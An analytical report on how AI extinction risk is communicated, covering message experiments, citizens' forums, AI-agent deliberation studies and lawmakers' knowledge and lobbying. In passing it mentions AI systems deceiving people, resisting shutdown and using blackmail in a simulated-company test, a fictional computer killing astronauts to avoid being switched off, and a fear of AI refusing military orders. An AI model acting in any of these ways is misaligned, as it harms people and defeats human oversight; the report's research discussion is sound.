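The study that compared fearful and hopeful messages is now mostly of historical interest. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford, probably in the summer of 2023. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control, and the fourth was a control group. The fearful article covered only the risks,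 the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which offset part of its effect.

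Roniger then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for it. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that hope works better than fear. Frightened readers were more likely to support the agency. Any advantage of the hopeful article seems to come from being more credible and convincing readers that regulation would work, which makes sense because someone who thinks AI is dangerous but impossible to control has little reason to want a new agency.

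Support for a six-month pause, by contrast, rose most among people who read the fearful article, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want a pause. Perhaps readers who have just learned that experts are making progress see less need to stop. People campaigning for a regulator might therefore reasonably choose a different article from people campaigning for a pause, even if they agree about the danger.

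The articles were randomly assigned, but people's belief that regulation could work was not. People who already trusted government may have been more likely both to hold this belief and to support the agency. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found a similar link between trusting the government to regulate AI and supporting regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought current European Union rules were appropriate. So to support new rules, people may need to believe both that existing ones are inadequate and that new ones would do better.

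A reader of Roniger's write-up noted that because the study used only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Roniger finds it hard to make solid recommendations from the study, and says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

### Does it matter who delivers the warning?

The best experiment on messengers found that they hardly mattered. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment and attributed it to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), negative information lowered people's rating of that effect by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and 30 when attributed to a journalist. Across all the outcomes, the messenger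 clearly affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

However, the two messengers were very similar, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. Energy use is also a more familiar subject than superintelligence. People may rely more on the speaker when the subject is superintelligence, because they can't judge the argument themselves. Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of company insiders, politicians or religious leaders as messengers on extinction risk. Religious leaders signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but we don't know whether their signatures persuade anyone who wouldn't be persuaded by a computer scientist's.

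Surveys can at least show whom people say they trust. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the source of the figures the Future of Life Institute published that autumn, asked 2,000 adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. Many trusted university researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. People who knew least about AI's current abilities trusted company executives and engineers as much as academics.

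*AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025) describes a study in which Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and two colleagues found that the public views AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. However, the most trusted speakers may not be the most persuasive. A former employee who criticises an AI company might persuade people who don't normally trust the industry, because the criticism goes against the speaker's own interests.

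Some campaigners are already paying for new messengers. In April, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a drive to sponsor social media posts and work with influencers such as the author and YouTuber Hank Green. An eight-week fellowship required creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, a topic that could include job losses or catastrophe. *Messages, frames and messengers* argues that AI safety campaigners lack the kind of research that the charity Climate Outreach provides for climate campaigners in Britain. The charity divides the public into seven groups by their values and studies what moves each group and whom it trusts.

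### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Campaigners disagree about whether to speak directly to the public about extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends speaking plainly and personally about catastrophic risks, starting from values that most people share. *Effective AI Outreach* calls for a mass movement and describes public outreach, including about catastrophe, as the most urgent cause in AI safety. The main argument for this approach is that people are unlikely to demand a halt to superintelligence unless they know why it might be dangerous.

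Others would start with harms people can see. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* quotes an activist who wants people to see AI as an issue in their "material lives" and not as an "abstract tech thing". Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over present harms could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots.

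The founder's essay cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Molly Russell's death drew attention to harmful content on Instagram, and the eventual law covered far more than that problem. But the act regulates what online services do, not which systems companies may build. Audits and testing might catch a dangerous AI system, but a company could comply with both and still develop superintelligence. A movement that started with chatbots and children would eventually have to argue separately for a prohibition.

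Real campaigns provide only weak evidence about which messages move people most. The essay contrasts about 300 people at a London march in February 2026 with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. But marching takes more effort than signing, and the march wasn't purely about extinction. PauseAI UK says it organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group focused on existing harms, and that the two groups were equally represented.

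Concrete cases can mobilize people, but the resulting protests have stayed local and focused on specific harms, according to Social Change Lab's article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). It describes how activists rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The article also says his case led to San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, but the city passed the ban in 2019, before his arrest.

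The two sides also disagree about whether warnings of extinction have already failed. The essay cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same foundation's report, among other polls, to claim that concern is holding steady at around 60%. The questions may differ, but these figures can't both describe the trend in public concern. Both accounts predate Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, which found widespread concern about human survival.

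Each strategy probably loses some people. One reader of the essay considers extinction risk "massively overblown" and wouldn't join a movement focused only on it, but would join one about harms that are already visible. A campaign that talks about jobs while its leaders mainly fear extinction could lose its supporters' trust when they find out. Campaigners could mention both extinction and present harms, since Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. They could also use different messages for different audiences, and the essay accepts that extinction risk can persuade members of parliament.

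### Persuading people is not the same as informing them

Message tests show which messages persuade people, whether or not those messages teach them anything. If a surgeon tested 18 descriptions of an operation and kept the one that persuaded the most patients to consent, those patients wouldn't necessarily understand the operation any better.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They say Adam Raine's death leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be, and that vivid stories like his help raise concern however rare the harm is. A campaign that relied on this effect would work partly by making people's estimates less accurate. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which describes an earlier experiment with short stories, is more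 cautious. It takes no position on whether more concern is good, and warns that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have with nuclear power.

Even an accurate message may be about the wrong decision. A parent who signs a petition after reading about a chatbot and a teenager has learned something about chatbots but nothing about loss of control, so the signature is weak evidence of whether they would consent to superintelligence. In the essay, the founder hopes that such a parent would go on to learn why developers can't reliably make these systems safe. This is plausible, but the essay includes no evidence for it. A plain warning about extinction does concern the right decision, but a purely frightening one leaves out the benefits and the disagreement among experts.

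Brodeur and colleagues found that one-sided messages about AI and the environment shifted people's policy views. Negative messages raised support for regulating AI companies by about 5 points on a 200-point scale, while positive ones raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15. All the messages lowered people's ratings of their own knowledge by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. This might be a good sign if people had realised that the subject was more complicated than they thought, but the researchers didn't test what people had learned.

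Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to see curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI (91% to 68%). However, the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who were already worried about AI would tend to score higher. This makes the results weaker evidence that better-informed people take both the risks and the benefits more seriously.

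An immediate pause was also among the three most popular approaches for low scorers but not for high scorers, whose first choice was to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals. These rankings are within each group, so they don't show which group supported a pause more. But they suggest that people who learn a lot about AI from a campaign could prefer strict regulation to a pause.

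## What do people conclude after deliberation?

People who know a lot about AI differ from everyone else in other ways, so a quiz can't show what the public would want if it knew more. Deliberative forums test this more directly by informing a group of ordinary citizens and then asking for their views. In the main forums on AI so far, participants mostly asked for safeguards, and in two they came away with a more positive view of AI. But none of the organisers asked them whether to slow or stop AI development.

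### How a forum works

*A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, a 2024 report by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, describes a panel that the Belgian government ran early that year. The panel followed most of the usual steps. The organisers posted invitations to 16,200 randomly selected addresses. They sent half of these to people in less favourable circumstances, who volunteer less often. In all, 1,170 people (about 7%) volunteered. The organisers drew 60 of them by lot, using quotas so that the group would roughly match the population in region, sex, education and other traits, but with extra young people. Each participant got €320, and parents got free childcare. Only three people dropped out.

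Participants then learn about the subject, usually from a booklet that sets out the arguments on each side. They discuss it in small groups, where a facilitator tries to stop the most confident people from dominating. They also question experts. The Belgians did this over three weekends before voting on nine "key messages" to politicians.

Citizens' panels and assemblies end with joint recommendations of this kind. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab instead uses Deliberative Polling, in which participants answer the same questionnaire before and after deliberating. The lab also surveys a control group that doesn't deliberate.

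Both formats should come closer to informed views than a poll, because an expert or another participant can correct mistakes, such as the common belief that a chatbot looks up answers in a database. People also have time to notice when two things they want might conflict, such as an immediate pause and slow development.

### What the forums asked and found

Stanford's lab has run the largest forums, three of them with AI companies:

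- In October 2023 it worked with Meta on a forum about how AI chatbots should deal with their users. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, gives the sample as 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, compared their answers with a control group's.
- Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a forum in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The control groups had 273 and 67 people.
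- In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash were partners.
- In another forum with Meta that month, 319 Americans discussed AI wearables, including data sharing and the roles of government and companies, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports.

*People Shaping AI*, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants in the forum on AI agents favoured using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent.

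The European forums were smaller but considered broader questions. The Belgians wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and asked the European Union to lead negotiations on global agreements about AI's development and use. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 40 people met in Switzerland for four days in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. The UK's People's Panel on AI had only 12 members. HVM, the firm that facilitated the panel, explains in *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) that members followed events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and then gave their verdict on AI. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, reports that their first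 recommendation was a global governing body for AI.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, consults people in many countries through its Global Dialogues. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announces a round on AI agents. The main questions are how much leeway agents should have and how to trade convenience against privacy and oversight.

### The question nobody asked

None of these organisers asked their participants to consider limits on development. The Stanford forums dealt only with how people and companies should use AI, so someone who thought companies should stop building more capable systems would have had little chance to say so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* likewise assumes that companies will keep deploying agents.

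The Belgian organisers asked about the "further evolution and development" of AI in Europe, but they assumed that development would continue. Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that this put any challenge to development itself outside the panel's scope. When participants considered a slowdown, they treated it as a danger because global agreements might hold Europe back while other powers carried on.

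The British and Swiss participants had more freedom. The Swiss chose their own five priorities, and loss of control wasn't among them, although it seems to have worried people in the region beforehand. The organisers recruited the assembly from 734 residents who had answered a survey. Of those residents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. The assembly made work a priority and proposed no pause, but the preamble to its report called for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously. That is probably the closest any of these forums came to proposing a limit on what companies may build. The participants may have found loss of control less urgent after four days of discussion, or they may have preferred problems that Swiss authorities could do something about.

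In September's Bryson Gillette poll, 58% of American voters opposed building superintelligence. Nobody knows whether they would still oppose it after deliberating for a few weekends.

### Why did participants come to like AI more?

The Belgians' average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though their first message warned of lost pay and rising unemployment. In Switzerland, the 39 participants who answered a final questionnaire reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before.

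Short warnings about AI had the opposite effect in experiments, most likely because people saw different material. The Belgian participants began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications, in fields such as health and job placement. They might have moved the other way if they had spent two days on the evidence for loss of control over AI. Neither forum had a control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from what people learned and how much came from spending several friendly weekends with people who work on AI.

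Petit and Oleart, who attended all three Belgian weekends, report that the organisers worried about how critical of AI the participants were in the early sessions, and changed their choice of experts for the last one to "re-balance" this. If that is right, some of the rise in trust came from the organisers' decision.

Petit and Oleart are critics of such panels, which they think mainly build support for existing policy that suits big technology companies. The Belgian report doesn't fit that description very well, because its participants called AI monopolies a possible danger to democracy and suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining. Even so, the scores are weak evidence that informed people worry less about AI.

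### Who writes the balanced material?

The Belgian organisers gave no briefing at the start because they thought any presentation of AI would impose a framework on the discussion. Petit and Oleart reply that other things shaped the discussion instead, including the demonstrations and a list of recommended books and films. The list included a book by Microsoft's president and the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a story about loss of control in which a computer kills astronauts to avoid being switched off.

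Stanford's lab has outsiders check its material. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked whether the material for its forum on AI agents was balanced and accurate. Such reviewers can catch errors and obvious slant, but they are less likely to object that the forum is about the wrong question, since the organisers have already chosen the topic.

Balanced material on superintelligence would be much harder to write. Giving equal space to "AI could kill everyone" and "this is speculation" would make experts look evenly divided, which they may not be. Dividing the space according to what experts believe means deciding who counts as an expert. AI Impacts' small polls suggested that the order of the arguments may matter too.

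The best solution may be to replace the neutral author with two opposing ones, one who wants a prohibition and one who wants to build superintelligence. Each could write their own case and check the other's for factual errors, and participants could call further witnesses. Participants would at least know whose argument they were reading. Asking them whether the organisers were fair isn't enough. Swiss participants rated the EPFL AI Center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice that an argument was left out if they have never heard it.

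### Sponsors, small samples and governments

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Companies have some good reasons to pay for them. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that firms competing for profit may overlook ordinary people's concerns, and a company that hears those concerns can change its product without waiting for a law. But the company has much less reason to ask whether it should build the product at all.

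Sponsorship by AI companies can't fully explain the missing question, because the Belgian government, a Swiss university and British charities didn't ask it either. These hosts can have interests of their own. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly, helped pay for it and supplied its main expert. The assembly then recommended lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example. EPFL's role may not have influenced this recommendation, since universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey before the assembly, at 57% compared with 10% for technology companies.

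The panels are also small. Even a perfectly random sample has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points with 60 people and about 28 with 12. Defenders of citizens' panels reply that they are meant to show which reasons people find convincing, which doesn't take thousands of participants. That justifies using small panels to make recommendations, but not to estimate what share of the public would agree. Quotas also can't fully correct for who volunteers. Only 177 of the 734 Swiss respondents were willing to give up four days, and these volunteers were more educated and slightly less right-wing than the rest. The organisers corrected much of this imbalance when they picked the final 40, but they couldn't correct for the panel being more interested in AI than the people who never answered the letter.

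Governments can also ignore the result. The EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act, their main AI law, two months before the Belgian panel first met. The participants asked for follow-up and complained that the Belgian media had shown little interest. Forums can have more influence when a vote follows. Irish assemblies discussed allowing same-sex marriage and abortion before voters approved both changes in national referendums.

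Giving a forum the final say would create a different problem. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, cited by Petit and Oleart, objects that everyone else would have to defer blindly to a few randomly chosen people. Sixty well-informed Belgians can't consent for eleven million others who haven't heard the arguments. Xiyue, who is sympathetic to assemblies, thinks they suit some questions about AI better than others (*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, 2026). Assemblies, like voters in general, seem better at judging how much risk is worth taking than at estimating how large a risk is.

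### Sending an AI agent instead

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to involve far more people. An AI agent interviews a person about a policy and then argues on their behalf in a written discussion with other people's agents. Another AI system drafts the policy and revises it as the agents talk. All eight authors are affiliated with Google DeepMind. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, May 2026) had already described a related system.

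Anthis and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated people. In 1,000 discussions, the simulated people wrote rules for swarms (groups of AI agents that work together). They agreed at the earliest opportunity every time, which suggests that they were too agreeable to represent a real public. The researchers therefore gave them a more contentious task, dividing a budget among four priorities.

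Another experiment ran 5,947 budget discussions among simulated people and measured each one's influence by how close the final budget came to the one they wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 each, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80. Simulated people had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. Speaking later and running on Anthropic's Claude also helped. The effects were modest. In a follow-up using only Google's models, stating numbers added about 2.5 points. But anyone could learn these tactics, and 80% of the human participants in the last experiment were at least moderately worried about such manipulation.

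In that experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting a budget. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an AI agent represented them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between using the single system and joining the discussion. That is the highest result from their three satisfaction measures; the other two give about 58% and 40%. People who joined the discussion talked to four AI agents, so nobody deliberated with another human. When the researchers asked participants whether they would prefer deliberating with other humans to using an agent, they split about evenly.

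The six topics were biological research, cybersecurity, deepfakes, the economy, education and privacy. Participants could give money to tight restrictions on using AI in biology, but they couldn't choose a general limit on building more capable systems.

People changed their own budgets by 15.4 points on average when they took part themselves and by 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, but informed consent depends on what the person understands, however well the agent argues. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) warn that too much automation could remove the friction that makes deliberation valuable and leave people less able to take part in democracy. Anthis and colleagues agree that agents should amplify human participation rather than replace it. They also suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that companies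 and governments can't share with the public. This might produce better policy, but a citizen whose agent approved a dangerous system based on secret evidence would not have given informed consent to it.

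## What do lawmakers know, and who informs them?

Lawmakers who vote on AI rarely get anything like the three weekends of preparation the Belgian panel had. If they act as trustees who use their own judgement, they need to understand the risks of superintelligence themselves. Most lawmakers probably don't understand these risks before someone briefs them, though there is little evidence. No published survey seems to have tested whether lawmakers can explain what superintelligence is or how people might lose control of it. The available surveys mostly ask officials what they think or how well informed they feel, and the rest of the evidence comes from campaigners who have met lawmakers.

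### What officials say in surveys

Many of the surveys are old. In 2022 and 2023, researchers asked officials from American counties, cities and townships what AI would do by 2050. Most expected more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and 62% thought AI would be good for innovation. The officials answered before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and their predictions don't show how well they understood AI. Local officials also have little say over whether companies build superintelligence.

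Only 23% of British members of parliament (MPs) felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, according to a YouGov poll of 108 MPs in May 2023, published in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Yet 44% were optimistic about AI, so at least a fifth of those polled were optimistic without feeling they understood its implications. Another 29% weren't sure whether to be optimistic or pessimistic, according to Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*. Most of those MPs may no longer be in parliament, since 335 of the 650 members were new after the 2024 election, according to Thomas's *Understanding Members of Parliament*.

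*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a December 2021 survey of American state legislators. The survey was sent to 7,355 legislators and 129 offices responded, a rate of about 2%, so the sample probably leans towards people who already cared about AI. Among respondents, 96% thought AI needed careful management and 65% wanted to start regulating it immediately. The survey introduced AI with examples such as spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis, so those who wanted regulation probably weren't thinking of limits on superintelligence.

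Newer surveys are small or don't measure what lawmakers know. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March poll that 40 state legislators answered. Most used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, while 40% of Republicans preferred state regulation and 24% were undecided. The percentages imply that only 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans replied, so 73% is 11 people. The poll covered the use and regulation of AI but didn't test the legislators' knowledge of it.

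The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the congressional aides surveyed supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. The word "reasonable" may have won some of that support if it appeared in the question. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* adds that Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers.

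Other parliaments have noticed the same gap. In Zambia, 59% of MPs and parliamentary staff said they understood the ethical issues around AI and 47% the privacy concerns, while 92% wanted continuous training, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organisation of national parliaments. According to a conference report from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, one of the main obstacles participants described was that members don't understand AI well enough to legislate on it.

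### What campaigners found when they met lawmakers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to ban superintelligence, began briefing UK parliamentarians in late 2024. After meeting more than 70 of them, its staff judged that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had done little more than occasionally use a chatbot for simple tasks, such as getting help with a speech. One aide said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", but aides generally knew slightly more than the parliamentarians.

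This is ControlAI's impression, since it didn't test anyone. A group that gives briefings also has some reason to think that lawmakers need them. The parliamentarians weren't a random sample. ControlAI first approached those with an interest in AI, who probably knew more than their colleagues, but someone who already understood the subject might have turned down an introductory briefing, so the figure could be too high or too low. It also covers only meetings up to mid-May 2025, and many more lawmakers have probably heard of superintelligence since.

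ControlAI adviser García Martínez describes meetings with lawmakers up to February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, no engineer programmed them to do so. About a third of Americans seem to have a similar misconception about chatbots.

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, reported similar gaps. Its director, Green-Lowe, wrote in 2025 that the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and found it "humbling and startling" how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. García Martínez quotes some of the group's examples. At least five offices didn't know that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. One member of the House of Representatives didn't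 know that people can't simply look inside a large language model and understand it. The director of a local office asked for help explaining what a data centre is.

These are a few striking examples from hundreds of meetings, and the group used them to argue that donors should fund more lobbying. Some are also weak evidence of ignorance about AI. Many AI researchers probably don't know what whistleblower law covers. Data centres have since been an issue in a midterm campaign, so few political staff are likely to still need to ask what one is.

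Lawmakers who worry about AI have different concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a House subcommittee held in April. One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about AI-generated pornography of real people. A third feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action on moral grounds. This third fear is about control, but it differs from warnings about extinction, which usually concern AI systems with too few scruples.

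### Very little time

Even lawmakers who want to learn about AI may have no one on their staff to ask. ControlAI estimates that an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time helping constituents with problems such as housing or benefits. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four. Members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, often have fewer, and some have none. If three people in an office of four help constituents, the fourth has to follow every bill and policy area, including AI.

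The US Congress has about 12,000 aides, whose average age is 27. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that staff numbers were shrinking while Americans sent Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and other messages a year. That is about 6,750 messages per aide, or 27 per working day. This volume also makes constituents a poor source of information about AI, because a careful letter about loss of control arrives among thousands of tour requests and complaints.

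Some congressional offices bring in technical experts as temporary fellows. Wagstaff advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI as a fellow in 2023 and 2024, after two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and draws on that experience in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026). A fellow with this much experience can answer questions that a young generalist staffer can't, but works for one office and eventually leaves.

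Lawmakers seem willing to look at information sent to them. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Offices engaged 28% more with emails that contained expert information, and 34% more with emails that told a story, than with a control email. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with either of the others. The result measures attention, and a legislator can open an email without learning much from it.

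### Libraries, hearings and chatbots

Parliaments employ their own researchers to fill some of these gaps. The House of Lords Library wrote a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, in which Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control.

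The briefing takes about 15 minutes to read. It explains passive and active loss of control, and describes a test in which AI models with harmless business goals used blackmail in a simulated company. It tells peers that current systems couldn't undermine human control, but that some had shown rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need. It also says that experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a serious risk. The rest covers what British governments have done and what outside groups recommend.

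The briefing is a fair summary of the evidence at the time, and probably among the best sources available to a busy peer. But it has only two sentences on superintelligence, one on the debate about whether it could threaten human existence, with a reference for each side, and one on ControlAI's wish to ban it. The recommendations all come from groups that want stronger safety measures, so a peer wouldn't find a developed argument against new rules. The claims about what AI can do are now at least a year old. Nobody has published how many peers read the briefing.

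Congress has a larger equivalent, the Congressional Research Service, which has a backlog of bill summaries. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the service tried to clear the backlog with AI, but less than 3% of the results met its standards. In June, the service's director told a House panel that $1.6 million would help it hire AI-focused staff and get a specialised model.

Parliamentarians can also question ministers. In a reply from December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd said the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" despite considerable uncertainty. She added that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was gathering evidence to help the government understand the risks. Peers learn the government's position from a reply like this, but little about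 the risk itself.

Lawmakers can also learn from colleagues. One speaker in a second Lords debate that January had co-chaired parliament's cross-party group on AI for nine years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A few members can know a lot even when average knowledge is low, and what they know may matter more than the average if other members follow their lead.

What lawmakers learn from a hearing depends on who testifies. Jacobson and colleagues compared two bills in Colorado. In 2021, insurance associations, chambers of commerce and insurance agents opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for radical changes to it, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and more Republicans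 voted for it than for the insurance bill. The academics may have helped, but the bills dealt with different subjects, so we can't tell how much.

In their survey, both parties on average ranked academics and think tanks second out of seven sources of information on the ethical and social effects of AI. They disagreed most about companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats. So a Republican and a Democrat with equal time to read about AI might get quite different information.

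In many congressional offices, members and staff now use AI chatbots to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. An analysis in Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* suggests that nearly 10% of motions in the Swedish parliament's 2025–26 session were partly written by AI.

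For an office with no AI specialist, a chatbot may well be the quickest way to learn about loss of control. But its maker is often a company that the lawmaker might have to regulate. The answers aren't necessarily slanted, though an aide new to the subject would struggle to notice if they were. Using chatbots for other tasks probably wouldn't help the aide much with this, since Americans who used them regularly understood them no better than anyone else.

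### Companies and campaigners

Companies have far more access to the British government than their critics do. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI in official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of them, or about five a week. Its meetings included 8.7 industry voices for every one from outside industry. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all the non-industry voices combined had 28. ControlAI had none at that department and about one with ministers elsewhere.

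Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they compiled the figures to help argue that ControlAI deserves more funding. They acknowledge this and note that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The department is responsible for helping the technology industry grow, so many of the meetings may have been about investment and had little to do with risk. The ministerial disclosures leave out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' political advisers, so the true number of meetings is probably higher.

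A bigger problem is that the ministerial figures don't cover backbenchers, the members who hold no government post and make up most of parliament. Backbench MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can calculate the same ratio for them. Several told ControlAI that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that they rarely heard about the risks. That fits the ministerial figures, but ControlAI had come to tell them about the risks, which may have influenced their answers.

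The Center for AI Policy counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in the United States in 2024. The center itself never had more than ten full-time employees. However, Amazon's 126 lobbyists also work on tax, deliveries and other matters, so the total overstates how many people were lobbying on AI. OpenAI's 18 are a better guide to the scale of AI lobbying, because AI is its main business. Companies and investors also try to influence lawmakers by spending on elections.

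Campaigners have been more successful with backbenchers and peers, who have less help and fewer visitors than ministers. About three ControlAI staff handled its British parliamentary work, and they visibly influenced the Lords debates. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Fairfax opened the January debate by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. Baroness Foster thanked the group in the second debate. A peer who read the Library's briefing and then listened to Lord Fairfax would have encountered ControlAI's case for regulation twice, from sources that might have seemed independent. By thanking ControlAI, the speakers at least made the connection public, whereas ministers don't usually say in their speeches which companies they met beforehand.

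## How are briefings on superintelligence designed?

ControlAI designs its briefings to persuade lawmakers who know little about AI to take a public position on extinction risk, often after a single meeting. The briefings explain fairly well why AI systems might be hard to control, but they include little about experts who disagree or the downsides of a prohibition. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work in the UK Parliament, has described the process in detail, from the first email to the follow-up.

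### Getting the meeting

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so ControlAI started emailing other parliamentarians without an introduction, and more agreed to meet than García Martínez expected. An office with no AI specialist gains a lot from 45 minutes with someone who will answer basic questions. If nobody replies, the briefers write again, because they think success depends on their email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. At the end of each meeting, they ask which colleagues might be interested.

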